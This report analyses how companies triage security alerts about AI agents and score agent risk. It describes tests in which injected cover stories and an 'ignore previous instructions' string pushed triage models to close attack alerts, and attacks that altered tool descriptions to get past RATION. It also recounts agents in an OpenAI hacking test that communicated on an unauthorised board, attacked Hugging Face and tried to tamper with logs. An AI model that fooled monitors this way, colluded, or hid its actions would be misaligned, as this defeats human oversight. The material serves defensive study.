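Even after software joins related findings into cases, the invented company will have more cases than its analysts can open. It has to decide which should interrupt someone, which can go on a repair list, and which it should only store.

### Four tests for an actionable signal

A finding is actionable if it has enough evidence, a responsible owner and an available response. Whether to interrupt someone with it also depends on what the company would lose if nobody looked at it until tomorrow or next month.

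The amount of evidence an alert needs depends on its type. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that triage alerts, with a separate evidence test for each of seven types. Two sign-ins pass if they are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for anyone to have travelled between them. A new user account passes if it has elevated privileges. These tests are easy to apply, but a finding can pass one and still have nobody to deal with it. Microsoft warns that if a compromised agent has no technical owner, an attacker who might have kept access for only minutes can keep it until the next manual audit of the directory.

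Three findings about the accounts-payable agent give three different results.

| Test | Payment to a bank account changed 11 minutes earlier | Permission to edit bank details | Email from an unfamiliar address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The email, the edit and the payment reference | The agent's settings and its written purpose | The address |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Engineer in finance IT | Nobody in particular |
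| Response | Hold or recall the payment | Remove the permission | Nothing worth doing ten times a day |
| Cost of delay | The money may be gone within hours | Small on any one day | None unless something follows |
| Decision | Alert now | Repair ticket with a deadline | Store |

The permission has the strongest evidence of the three, because anyone can read it in the settings. It still shouldn't raise an alert, because finance IT can deal with it during working hours just as well as an analyst could overnight. The ticket needs a deadline, though, or the permission may still be there when the fraud happens. The email should stay in storage unless a related event occurs. If the agent then edits that supplier's bank details, software should retrieve the email and attach it to the case.

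### Four ways to shorten the queue

Deduplication combines repeated alerts about the same thing. If an agent fails to sign in 40 times, an analyst needs only one alert with a count. But the software may treat a new attack as a repeat. Suppose it allows each agent only one alert every six hours, and the accounts-payable agent triggers one at 09:04. An analyst phones the supplier, confirms the new bank account and closes the case. If an attacker diverts another supplier's payment at noon, no alert fires. The software should compare the supplier and the receiving account before combining two alerts.

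Suppression switches off alerts for activity that the company knows to be harmless. In one of Canale's tests, software recorded which rules fired on which entities during a 12-hour warm-up of harmless activity, then ignored those combinations. False positives fell from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks found fell from 69% to 60%. That is a very good trade-off, but Canale knew which simulated activity was harmless, and a real company can't be sure that no attacker was active during its warm-up.

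A broad exception can easily hide fraud. The accounts-payable agent often changes suppliers' bank details for legitimate reasons, so an engineer might suppress all alerts about those changes. It would be safer to suppress an alert only if someone has phoned the supplier and recorded the call, and to give the exception an expiry date.

Analysts work down a ranked list of the remaining cases until they run out of time, so they miss any real attack ranked below that point. In Canale's simulation, a team that opened the ten highest-scored dossiers each day would have found 46% of attacks with the graph method and 25% with tuned rules. The simulated company has about 35 attacks a day, so ten dossiers could hardly cover them all, but the difference between the methods is still informative.

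A fixed score threshold doesn't guarantee that the queue will fit the budget. Canale set thresholds on some simulated worlds and applied them to seven others. The better methods averaged about ten false positives a day, as intended, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven worlds. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an OWASP warning that attackers may also flood the queue with requests for human review to exhaust the reviewers.

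Direct routing sends rare, severe events to a person regardless of how they rank. It suits payments to a bank account changed within the past day, because a rule for these produces only about one harmless alert a week. But an attacker can avoid that rule by waiting 25 hours after the change before sending the invoice, and direct routing misses any event that nobody thought to list. In Canale's complete system, direct routing added at most 1.9 percentage points to the share of attacks found, probably because most severe events would have ranked high anyway.

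### What a language model loses when it closes alerts

Many companies would like a language model to read alerts before analysts do. Canale gave a model each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the people and devices involved. The model returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the events it had relied on. If the verdict was "benign" and the confidence was at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

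The test covered a day and a half of simulated activity that included 73 attacks, 39 of which the detectors had found. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Triage method | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with severe events routed around it | 2.0 | 9 |
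| Gemini 4, searching for evidence with tools | 9.3 | 9 |

When applied to every alert, the two models removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31–44% of the attacks that the detectors had already found. For a team that could have read all 33 false alerts a day, the harm from missing those attacks far outweighs the benefit of reading fewer alerts.

It looks different for a team that is already overwhelmed. If the invented company's 1,009 daily alerts went through a model with the same error rates, about 100 false alerts and five or six real ones would remain. Analysts who opened 20 of these a day at random would find about one real problem a day, instead of one every six days. The company would have to accept that nobody would ever look at the three or four real alerts the model filtered out, and Canale's results don't show that these would be the least serious.

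None of the models' answers cited an event that wasn't there, so the mistakes didn't come from invented evidence. When Canale added text such as "ignore previous instructions" to log fields that an attacker controls, Flash-Lite closed one extra case and Gemini 4 closed none. Plausible cover stories worked much better, such as a note that the operations team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent fix. Canale had another model write these stories, see only the verdict, and try again. Of the attacks that Flash-Lite had not already closed without any added text, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and no more in the next three.

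A fraudulent email to the accounts-payable agent would normally include a cover story, such as a merger or a closed bank branch, and that story could also mislead a triage model.

Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small open-weight model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others. The main rewards were:

| Model's answer | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
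|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to a person | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert gives an average reward of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and sending it to a person gives 0.5p. Closing therefore gives the higher reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of involving a stolen payment, even though a phone call to the supplier would settle the question.

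After this training, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of alerts about attack types it had not seen, depending on the run, up from 36% before. Canale suggests the reward caused the increase but couldn't test this directly. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, without the reward, brought the figure down to 13%.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then put fixed rules around the model. Rare, severe events go straight to analysts, and so does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model can close any other alert only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

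Across three simulated worlds, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of these regardless of the model's answer, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It lost four attacks on three new worlds, so losing none the first time was partly luck, but four is still a large improvement on losing a third.

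Repeated alerts about the same attack also helped. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts containing real attack events, but the graph method had raised other alerts on the accounts and devices involved, and the model always left at least one of those open. If a company merged all of an attack's alerts into one case before the model read them, a single wrong verdict could keep the whole attack from reaching the analyst. It may be safer to have the model judge each alert separately and then merge only the ones that reach the analyst.

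The confidence rule works only if the model's stated confidence is informative. The small trained model always output a confidence of 0.9, because every training example did, so the rule never stopped it. After one round of ordinary training, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the confidence rule. The rule based on the risk score still kept the other 102 from being missed, because it doesn't use anything the model reports about itself.

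Rules for closing alerts don't help when an attack never triggers an alert. The complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale considered when tuning the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types written later. Most of that drop occurred before anything reached the model. A vendor's product could therefore do very well in tests on familiar attacks but miss most new ones.

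### CORTEX and AIDA

Splitting triage among several language-model agents may also reduce mistakes. In CORTEX, one agent sorts each alert by type, others collect evidence, and another writes the verdict. An alert goes to a person if any check flags it for escalation. Wei and colleagues used records of real investigations to compare CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools. They reported a false-positive rate of 14.2% for CORTEX and 24.9% for the single agent. For alerts that needed action, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for CORTEX and 0.66 for the single agent. CORTEX was slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert compared with 45.

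The false-positive figure is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues define it using alerts that the system wrongly labelled "non-actionable", which would normally count as missed attacks, not false alarms. They don't report recall separately, so a buyer can't tell how many real attacks CORTEX dismissed. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a company in this field.

CORTEX also files alerts with insufficient evidence under "non-actionable". This is risky because an empty search result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The October study by Tsegai and colleagues demonstrates the risk. They gave five common types of triage agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let the agents search the logs. The ReAct agent, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of the real attacks when its searches returned no records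 at all, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

Asking an agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. One self-checking method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues' own system, AIDA, separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. The third agent can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the case. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five common methods. It wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless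 alerts.

At those rates, the invented company's analysts would receive about 12 false alerts and nearly all 9 real ones each day, which is within their capacity to review. The model calls would cost about $110 a day. The estimate of false alerts is optimistic because three routine kinds of alert, such as successful mail logins, made up 96% of the harmless ones in the benchmark. A changed bank account is harder to clear because the deciding evidence may be an unlogged phone call.

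The full team of agents may not be necessary. In a smaller test, the evidence-gathering agent alone found the same 92.6% of attack alerts as all three agents. It raised somewhat more false alarms but used less than a fifth of the tokens. The choice of model mattered much more. With the same instructions, one small model reached an F1 score of 0.952 and another only 0.098.

CORTEX and AIDA were tested on different alerts, so their scores don't show which is better. AIDA's rule for dismissals is the more useful idea for a company to copy, because wrongly dismissing an alert may mean losing the payment, which is worse than having an analyst spend fifteen minutes on a wrong escalation.

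### Responding to a risky agent in Entra

After a person has examined the case, the software has to offer a suitable response. Microsoft Entra gives administrators four actions to choose from when it has marked an agent as risky, and companies can also block agents automatically.

| Response | What it does |
|---|---|
| Confirm compromise | Sets the risk to High and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents |
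| Confirm safe | Sets the risk to None and tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity |
| Dismiss risk | Clears this risk but lets Entra keep flagging similar activity |
| Disable | Stops the agent from signing in to Entra and connected applications |
| Block by risk level | Refuses access automatically when the agent reaches the chosen level |

A risk level doesn't stop anything by itself. Microsoft points out that unless a policy acts on it, Entra can record that an agent is high-risk and still issue the tokens an attacker needs. Microsoft provides a template for blocking high-risk agents and also describes a Microsoft-managed policy that blocks them automatically. A company should check that one of these policies is switched on before relying on the score.

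It should also check what the block covers. In Entra, a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply to the user accounts paired with them. If the company blocked the accounts-payable agent's identity, the agent's mailbox account could keep working. The agent also pays suppliers through an old service account in the finance system, and a policy for agent identities or their paired user accounts wouldn't cover it. The agent could therefore submit another payment while an administrator saw it listed as "blocked".

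Disabling an agent leaves its permissions in place, so if someone switches it back on, it can use all of them again without fresh approval. After the fraud, finance IT should remove the agent's permission to edit bank details before anyone restarts it.

### How a wrong "safe" label spreads

"Confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" both remove an agent from the list, so a busy analyst could confuse them. Suppose Entra flags the accounts-payable agent for signing in unusually often at the end of the quarter. The activity is unusual but harmless, and Microsoft intends "dismiss" for such cases. If the analyst chooses "confirm safe" instead, Entra may stop flagging similar spikes, including those from an attacker with a stolen token.

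The mistake is hard to notice afterwards because, if the label works as described, similar activity produces fewer alerts and nobody has a reason to look at the label again. An attacker can also cause the mistake deliberately by giving the analyst a believable reason for the first suspicious event and then repeating the event.

It is unclear how strongly one label affects later detections. Microsoft's guidance for agents doesn't define "similar" or give an expiry date for a label. For ordinary sign-ins, Microsoft tells administrators that after they confirm one as safe, similar ones shouldn't count as risky. According to an older version of its documentation, the feedback went to Microsoft's machine-learning systems, but a label didn't by itself prevent future flags. An analyst who isn't sure should choose "dismiss", because that risks only another alert.

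Zenity's product has a similar weakness in how it closes exposures, which are agent configurations that leave a path open to an attacker. It closes an exposure automatically once someone resolves at least one contributing problem. That works if the attacker needs every problem, because fixing any one of them blocks the path. But suppose an exposure combines the accounts-payable agent's unverified invoice reader with its permission to edit bank details. If finance IT replaces the reader, Zenity could close the exposure even though a supplier's email could still lead the agent to change an account.

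Incidents have stricter rules. A person must review them, and Zenity never automatically closes one if someone has confirmed that an attacker exploited the agent. Users can reopen any case and tell Zenity whether the risk was accurate. That feedback helps Zenity improve its detections, but it carries the same danger as Entra's label if users mark real attacks as false positives.

### What a wrong block costs

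Blocking the accounts-payable agent by mistake would delay about 40 payments on a normal day and 130 on its busiest day. If the company also suspended the shared service account, the two other programs that use it would stop too, bringing the total to about 120 delayed payments on a normal day. Some suppliers would charge late fees, and staff would have to enter urgent payments by hand.

A fault in the detection system can cause many wrong blocks at once. In April 2025, Microsoft mistakenly logged some users' sign-in tokens and then cancelled them, which generated false alerts that the users' credentials had leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes users who lost access as a result. Administrators could restore it by marking the affected users as safe, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers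 Mass Account Lockouts*. These accounts belonged to people, but a company that applies the same automatic block to all its agents could face the same problem. An administrator rushing to clear hundreds of accounts could also mark a stolen one as safe.

Waiting for a person also gives an attacker more time. In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, while people who reviewed every alert contained 32 after a median of 28.7 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity. The accounts-payable agent paid the attacker eleven minutes after changing the bank details, so a typical automatic response would have come before the payment and a typical human response after it.

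The company can avoid choosing between those two by automatically holding the suspicious payment, leaving the agent running, and asking the head of accounts payable to decide. At one false alarm a week, this would delay one legitimate payment a week.

### Scoring the request instead of the agent

Deciding whether to hold a payment requires judging that payment rather than the agent as a whole. An agent's score is useful for deciding whose permissions to review, but it is the same whether the agent is looking up a phone number or sending money to a stranger.

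Kurtz and Krawiecka propose scoring each access request by how sensitive the data is, how hard the action would be to reverse, how far the request departs from the agent's normal behaviour, and how well it fits the agent's task. A company would choose its own weights. With equal weights and invented values between 0 and 1, the accounts-payable agent's requests might score as follows.

| Request | Sensitivity | Hard to reverse | Unusual | Outside the task | Average |
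|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Pay a familiar account | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Pay the account it has just changed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.58 |

In this proposal, a high score leads a separate model to compare the request with the written description of the agent's task before any person is involved. If the two match, the company logs the request more carefully and may let it proceed. If they don't, the software refuses the request or asks a person. Kurtz and Krawiecka want this model kept apart from the agent's own context, so that one malicious email can't mislead both the model and the agent.

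With a threshold of 0.5, the check would apply to both the bank-detail change and the payment that followed. It should stop the change, which isn't part of the agent's job. But if the change got through, the check might approve the payment, because paying suppliers is part of the agent's job. The checker therefore needs the earlier steps as well as the current request.

Kurtz and Krawiecka present the score as a research proposal. They give no tested weights or thresholds, and nobody has yet shown how many harmless requests the score would interrupt.

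### RATION's running limits

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes and tests a system that also checks each action but keeps a running total for the task. The team is from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities. They keep a total because permitted actions can add up to harm. For example, a malicious log entry might lead an agent to keep restarting a service until nobody can use it, even though the agent is allowed to restart it.

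RATION takes firm limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or no more than three emails. It bases softer limits on records of which tools similar tasks used, how many calls they made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted an outsider, and how many tokens they used. It normally sets the numerical soft limits at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

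A language model prepares the limits before the task starts, and ordinary code enforces them. If the agent breaks a firm limit or calls a tool that isn't on the list, RATION blocks the call. If it would exceed one of the softer numerical limits, RATION pauses the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half. After n pauses, the limit is:

New limit = original limit × 1.5ⁿ

Raising the limit after each pause keeps a legitimate long task from stopping at every step, but it also lets an agent that keeps retrying get through. Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally makes one change per task, the payment itself, so its limit is 1. In the fraud, editing the bank details uses up that limit, and the payment would be a second change. RATION pauses the payment and raises the limit to 1.5, then pauses it again and raises the limit to 2.25, so the payment goes through on the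 third try. A limit that starts at 8 changes would exceed 100 after seven pauses.

Firm limits don't have this weakness, but RATION takes them from a trusted user's request, and the accounts-payable agent gets its work from suppliers' emails, which RATION rightly treats as untrusted. The company would have to write standing limits itself, for example that the agent may pay only accounts that have been on file for at least a day.

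### How well RATION worked

Du and colleagues tested RATION against indirect prompt injection on four sets of simulated tasks. Each cell shows the result without RATION and then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
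| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These results are strong because many defences block attacks by preventing the agent from working. On DTap, a defence that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, below RATION's rate, but agents completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack. About one attack in six still got past RATION on DTap, which is the newest and hardest of the four.

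Most of the protection came from the firm limits. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals cut it to 9.1%. The list of usual tools brought the rate to 5.9% and the softer numerical limits to 1.4%, but agents completed fewer tasks with the softer limits. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the softer limits stopped no additional attacks. A company could start with a few firm limits on payments and add the others later.

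RATION also reduced unsafe behaviour when there was no attack. In one test, agents that met a "page not found" error did something unsafe, such as trying addresses the user hadn't asked for, in 83.3% of runs without RATION and in none with it.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often. In the telecoms tasks, ordinary attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, while two methods that kept adjusting their attacks reached 12.0% and 15.7%. They mostly succeeded by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. The accounts-payable agent's invoice reader has no known maintainer, so the company would need to take this extra step.

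RATION also had suitable records to learn from in the benchmark tests, because Du and colleagues set its softer limits using other tasks from the same benchmark. When a request matches no known type of task, RATION allows every tool and uses its loosest limits. A company that has just deployed a new kind of agent would therefore get much less from the softer limits.

The agent normally handles RATION's pauses itself, though Du and colleagues suggest that a company could ask the user instead. Asking a security analyst would be impractical. About 5% of harmless tasks exceed a limit set at the 95th percentile, so the invented company's 50,000 daily tasks would produce about 2,500 interruptions a day, 125 times its alert budget. The company could instead let the agent handle the first pause and alert a person only when the agent tries to break a firm limit on payments or keeps retrying a payment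 that RATION has already paused.

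## Testing whether the scores find the right agents

The invented company can now rank its 2,000 agents by their settings, their behaviour or both, but it still doesn't know whether the highest-ranked agents are the ones that will cause harm.

### What a fair test needs

The company should save every agent's score before the period it wants to test, because an incident can change the score that was supposed to predict it. For example, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a scoring system from the security company Adversa AI, gives each agent an attack-surface score for how easily someone could compromise it. According to the *AIRQ Introduction*, a documented real-world incident can add 2 points to one of the ten factors behind that score. For the factor with the largest weight, that raises the score by up to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. If the company compared today's scores with last year's incidents,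 the agents that had incidents would score higher partly because the incidents had raised their scores.

The test also needs outcomes, such as a payment to the wrong person or a leak of customer data. Alerts can't replace outcomes because most alerts are false. Whoever decides what counts as an incident shouldn't know the agents' scores.

Even then, using the scores can distort the test. Analysts who watch high-scoring agents more closely will find more of those agents' incidents, which makes the scores look more accurate than they are. Repairing those agents has the opposite effect, because it prevents incidents the scores correctly predicted. If the accounts-payable agent starts the year rated Critical and finance IT removes its permission to edit bank details in February, a year without fraud doesn't prove the rating wrong. The company should therefore record its repairs and inspect a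 random sample of low-scoring agents as carefully as the high-scoring ones.

Test results also depend on the kinds of incident used. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agent products with AIRQ. It reports that confirmed real-world compromises have mostly come through connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while prompt injection, which hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, remains mostly a laboratory demonstration. A score that weights prompt injection heavily might therefore do badly when tested on this year's incidents, but do well on next year's if these attacks become common.

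Finally, the score has to beat a simple rule that takes almost no effort to apply, such as "review every agent that can change data without approval". A rule that fits nearly every agent is no use as a comparison. For example, Neelou and colleagues found the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outbound actions in 98% of their agents, so a rule based on the trifecta would select almost all of them for review.

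### Calibration and the top of the list

Suppose the company saves its scores on 1 January, and the scorer also assigns a probability to each level. By the end of the year, 40 agents have had a confirmed incident.

| Level on 1 January | Agents | Stated chance of an incident | Expected agents with incidents | Actual agents with incidents | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 200 | 10% | 20 | 12 | 6% |
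| High | 400 | 3% | 12 | 12 | 3% |
| Medium | 600 | 1% | 6 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Low | 800 | 0.25% | 2 | 7 | 0.9% |

A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often incidents occur. This score predicted the correct total of 40 incidents and put the risk levels in the right order, but it was calibrated only for the High level. It overstated the risk of Critical agents and understated the risk of Low agents, which had more than three times as many incidents as predicted.

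Nobody can check KYA's or Lakera's levels this way, because neither scorer assigns them probabilities. A KYA score of 100 doesn't mean that an incident is certain, or twice as likely as at a score of 50.

A company that only wants to know where to start can instead measure precision among the top-ranked agents. Suppose it has 100 hours for reviews, enough for 200 agents at half an hour each. It could choose the 200 by score, at random from all agents, or at random from the 500 that can change data without approval.

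| How the company chooses 200 agents | Agents with incidents among them | Precision | Share of all 40 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2% | 10% |
| At random from the 500 that fit the simple rule | 10 | 5% | 25% |
| The 200 highest scores | 12 | 6% | 30% |

The score finds only two more problem agents than the simple rule, a difference that could easily be luck, though a seller could truthfully say that it finds three times as many as chance. To find out whether the score is better than the rule, one company would need several years of incidents, or several companies would have to pool their results.

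### Agreement between AgentRiskBOM's two scorers

AgentRiskBOM, the format for recording what an agent may do, comes with a main scorer and a second one that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. Dutta and Moharir ran both on their 13 open-source agents and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is:

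ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n, the number of agents, is 13, and the result was 0.73. This means a typical agent's two ranks differed by nearly three places. With so few agents the estimate is rough, and the usual approximation gives a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.9.

The two scorers gave the same label to 6 of the 13 agents (46%). Even with five possible labels, this is weak evidence of agreement, because the main scorer put 12 of the agents in just two bands. It rated the remaining agent High and none Low or Critical. At least 6 agents must therefore share a band, and giving every agent that band's label would have matched the main scorer at least as often as the second scorer did.

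Dutta and Moharir reasonably conclude that the order doesn't depend entirely on one formula. However, the two scorers read the same records, so if a record omits a tool, both scores will be wrong in the same direction. The comparison includes no incidents, so it can't show whether AutoGPT, which scored highest, causes more harm than the other 12 agents.

### KYA's 1,200 attack probes

Quadri tested the open-source scorer KYA with 1,200 hostile prompts from two public attack kits, PyRIT and Garak. The prompts covered five kinds of attack:

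- prompt injection
- theft of data
- impersonation
- jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules
- attempts to gain extra powers

KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them, or 89%. Most of the 132 misses were prompt injections spread over several turns of a conversation.

Both blocked and flagged actions count as successes in the 89%, although a flagged action still goes ahead and leaves a record. Quadri points out that a company that treats flags as information gets a weaker guarantee than the headline figure suggests. For the diverted payment, a flag would count as a success even if nobody read it before the bank sent the money.

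The result also doesn't include a false positive rate for ordinary prompts, which matters because software that flagged everything would have detected 100% of the probes. Quadri rightly describes the figure as a measure of coverage for one part of KYA, not of the whole system's performance. It measures runtime detection, not whether an agent rated Critical on its settings is more dangerous than one rated Medium.

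A separate KYA test, also with 1,200 trials, covered the checks that an outside recommendation to change KYA's weights must pass. KYA rejected the bad recommendation in every trial. But Quadri designed each one to fail a particular check, for example by giving it an expiry date in the past, so the test confirms that the checks run but doesn't show whether they would withstand a clever attacker.

Quadri links the 11% of missed probes to a proof by Aran Nayebi that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. Quadri considers the misses consistent with a limit that applies to every outside filter. The proof rules out a perfect detector, but it doesn't show that 89% is the most a detector can catch, and a better one might well catch many of the 132 missed probes.

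The closest thing to a test of KYA's risk score uses a real incident from July 2025, when an autonomous coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a production database. Quadri reconstructed the agent's settings from the public account and got a score of 91, which is Critical. Quadri calls this "one data point, not a calibration study" and doesn't claim that KYA would have prevented the deletion.

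The score of 91 is weak evidence even as one data point, because Quadri chose the agent after the incident and worked from an account of what had gone wrong. Another test in the same paper gives a "Replit-style" agent 100, so small choices in the reconstruction change the score. The simple rule would also have picked out an agent that could change production data without approval. KYA's published points also put the invented company's 500 meeting-notes agents in the Critical band, and a Critical rating for one dangerous agent is much less useful without knowing how many harmless agents were rated the same.

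### Adversa's 76%

Neelou and colleagues report that "Tool execution alone explains 76% of blast radius variance" across their 100 agents. Variance measures how much the agents' blast-radius scores differ from the average. Explaining 76% of it means that predictions based on tool execution have 76% less squared error than predicting the average for every agent. Adversa AI changed the meaning in its launch announcement by dropping the word "variance" and writing that tool execution explains 76% "of an agent's blast radius".

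The result would be useful if someone had measured blast radius separately, for example by counting the systems each agent could damage in a test. In AIRQ, blast radius is a weighted sum of six factors, each scored from 0 to 4. AIRQ's attack-surface score includes a tool-execution factor, which covers shell, code and API execution, file access, credential exposure, and checks on tool output.

The table compares the two and adds invented scores for the accounts-payable agent and for a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

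| Blast-radius factor | Weight | Also part of tool execution? | Accounts-payable agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20% | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| File access | 15% | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Network access | 20% | No | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | 15% | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Acting without approval | 15% | No | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 15% | No | 0 | 2 |
| **Blast radius out of 10** | | | **3.3** | **7.1** |

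Three of the six factors, which carry half the total weight, cover properties that also count towards tool execution. Adversa AI argues that this isn't double-counting, because the attack-surface score measures how easily an attacker can reach a capability and the blast radius measures the damage it allows. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the scores independent. An agent with full shell access will tend to score high on both, especially because the same AI pipeline produces both scores from the same evidence. People review what the pipeline flags.

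For a rough estimate of how much the overlap could matter, suppose the tool-execution score combined only the three shared factors, using AIRQ's weights, and all six factors varied by the same amount. Tool execution would then explain 50% of the variance through arithmetic alone if the six factors were unrelated, and 78% if every pair had a modest correlation of 0.3. Some correlation is likely, because agents that can run code usually have network access too.

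Neelou and colleagues don't explain how they measured tool execution for this result. They may have used the factor's score or a yes or no, so we can't calculate how much of the 76% is circular, though some of it almost certainly is. The finding supports asking early whether an agent can run code, but it doesn't show that the answer predicts real losses.

The same caution applies to their figures for sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment. They report that sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6, and that isolation in a cloud or container cuts it by a factor of about 6. But AIRQ's defence score already gives points for isolation, so if residual risk is calculated from that score, isolated agents would have less of it even if isolation had never stopped an attack.

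The invented scores also show that blast radius leaves out how much money an agent can move. The accounts-payable agent gets 3.3, only Medium, although it can send the company's money to a stranger and has the maximum score for acting without approval. Four of the six factors cover technical powers such as running code and reaching files.

AIRQ's overall score would be harder still to test against harm. It combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defences (D):

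AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A higher score is meant to indicate lower risk. When D is 7, which Adversa AI treats as adequate, the formula reduces to B. With defences at that level, the coding agent would score 7.1 ("Minimal Risk") and the accounts-payable agent 3.3 ("High Risk"), even though the coding agent could do more damage.

Adversa AI chose this on purpose. The score represents how much capability a company can take on when the defences match it, so an agent that does little gets a worse score. That may help a buyer who wants a powerful product, but a security team that sorts its agents by this score could review them in the wrong order. The scoring is also hard to reconcile with the advice from Neelou and colleagues to value a small blast radius as much as a long list of defences.

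### The Hugging Face attack

Incidents can at least show whether there were warning signs and how long people took to act on them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

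About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary posted the next day under the same title, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's August account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, helps establish the timing.

| Date in July | Event |
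|---|---|
| 7–13 | Agents use the message board, and many of them attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI therefore made the connection seven days after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public. There had been plenty of activity to notice, with 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages over a week. But that is only about eight messages a day per agent, so monitoring that judged each agent separately might have found little. The total was far more unusual, since isolated agents shouldn't have been exchanging any messages.

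A commercial risk score might not have caught this attack. These agents were taking a hacking test, so a scorer would probably have rated them dangerous from the start. If all 1,200 had the same settings, a score based on settings would have been the same for each of them, although about 500 didn't join the attack. An alert on the message board or the log tampering might have helped, but only if someone had been watching for it and had the authority to stop the test.

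The incident is also a poor guide to the invented company's risks. A laboratory's hacking test differs in almost every way from an agent's work paying invoices, and one incident can't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

### What happened with software flaws

Security teams have had a similar problem with CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws. CVSS measures how serious a flaw is, including how easily someone could exploit it, but not how likely attackers are to do so. Most flaws with high scores never have a known attack, so a company that fixes everything above 7 spends much of its time on flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

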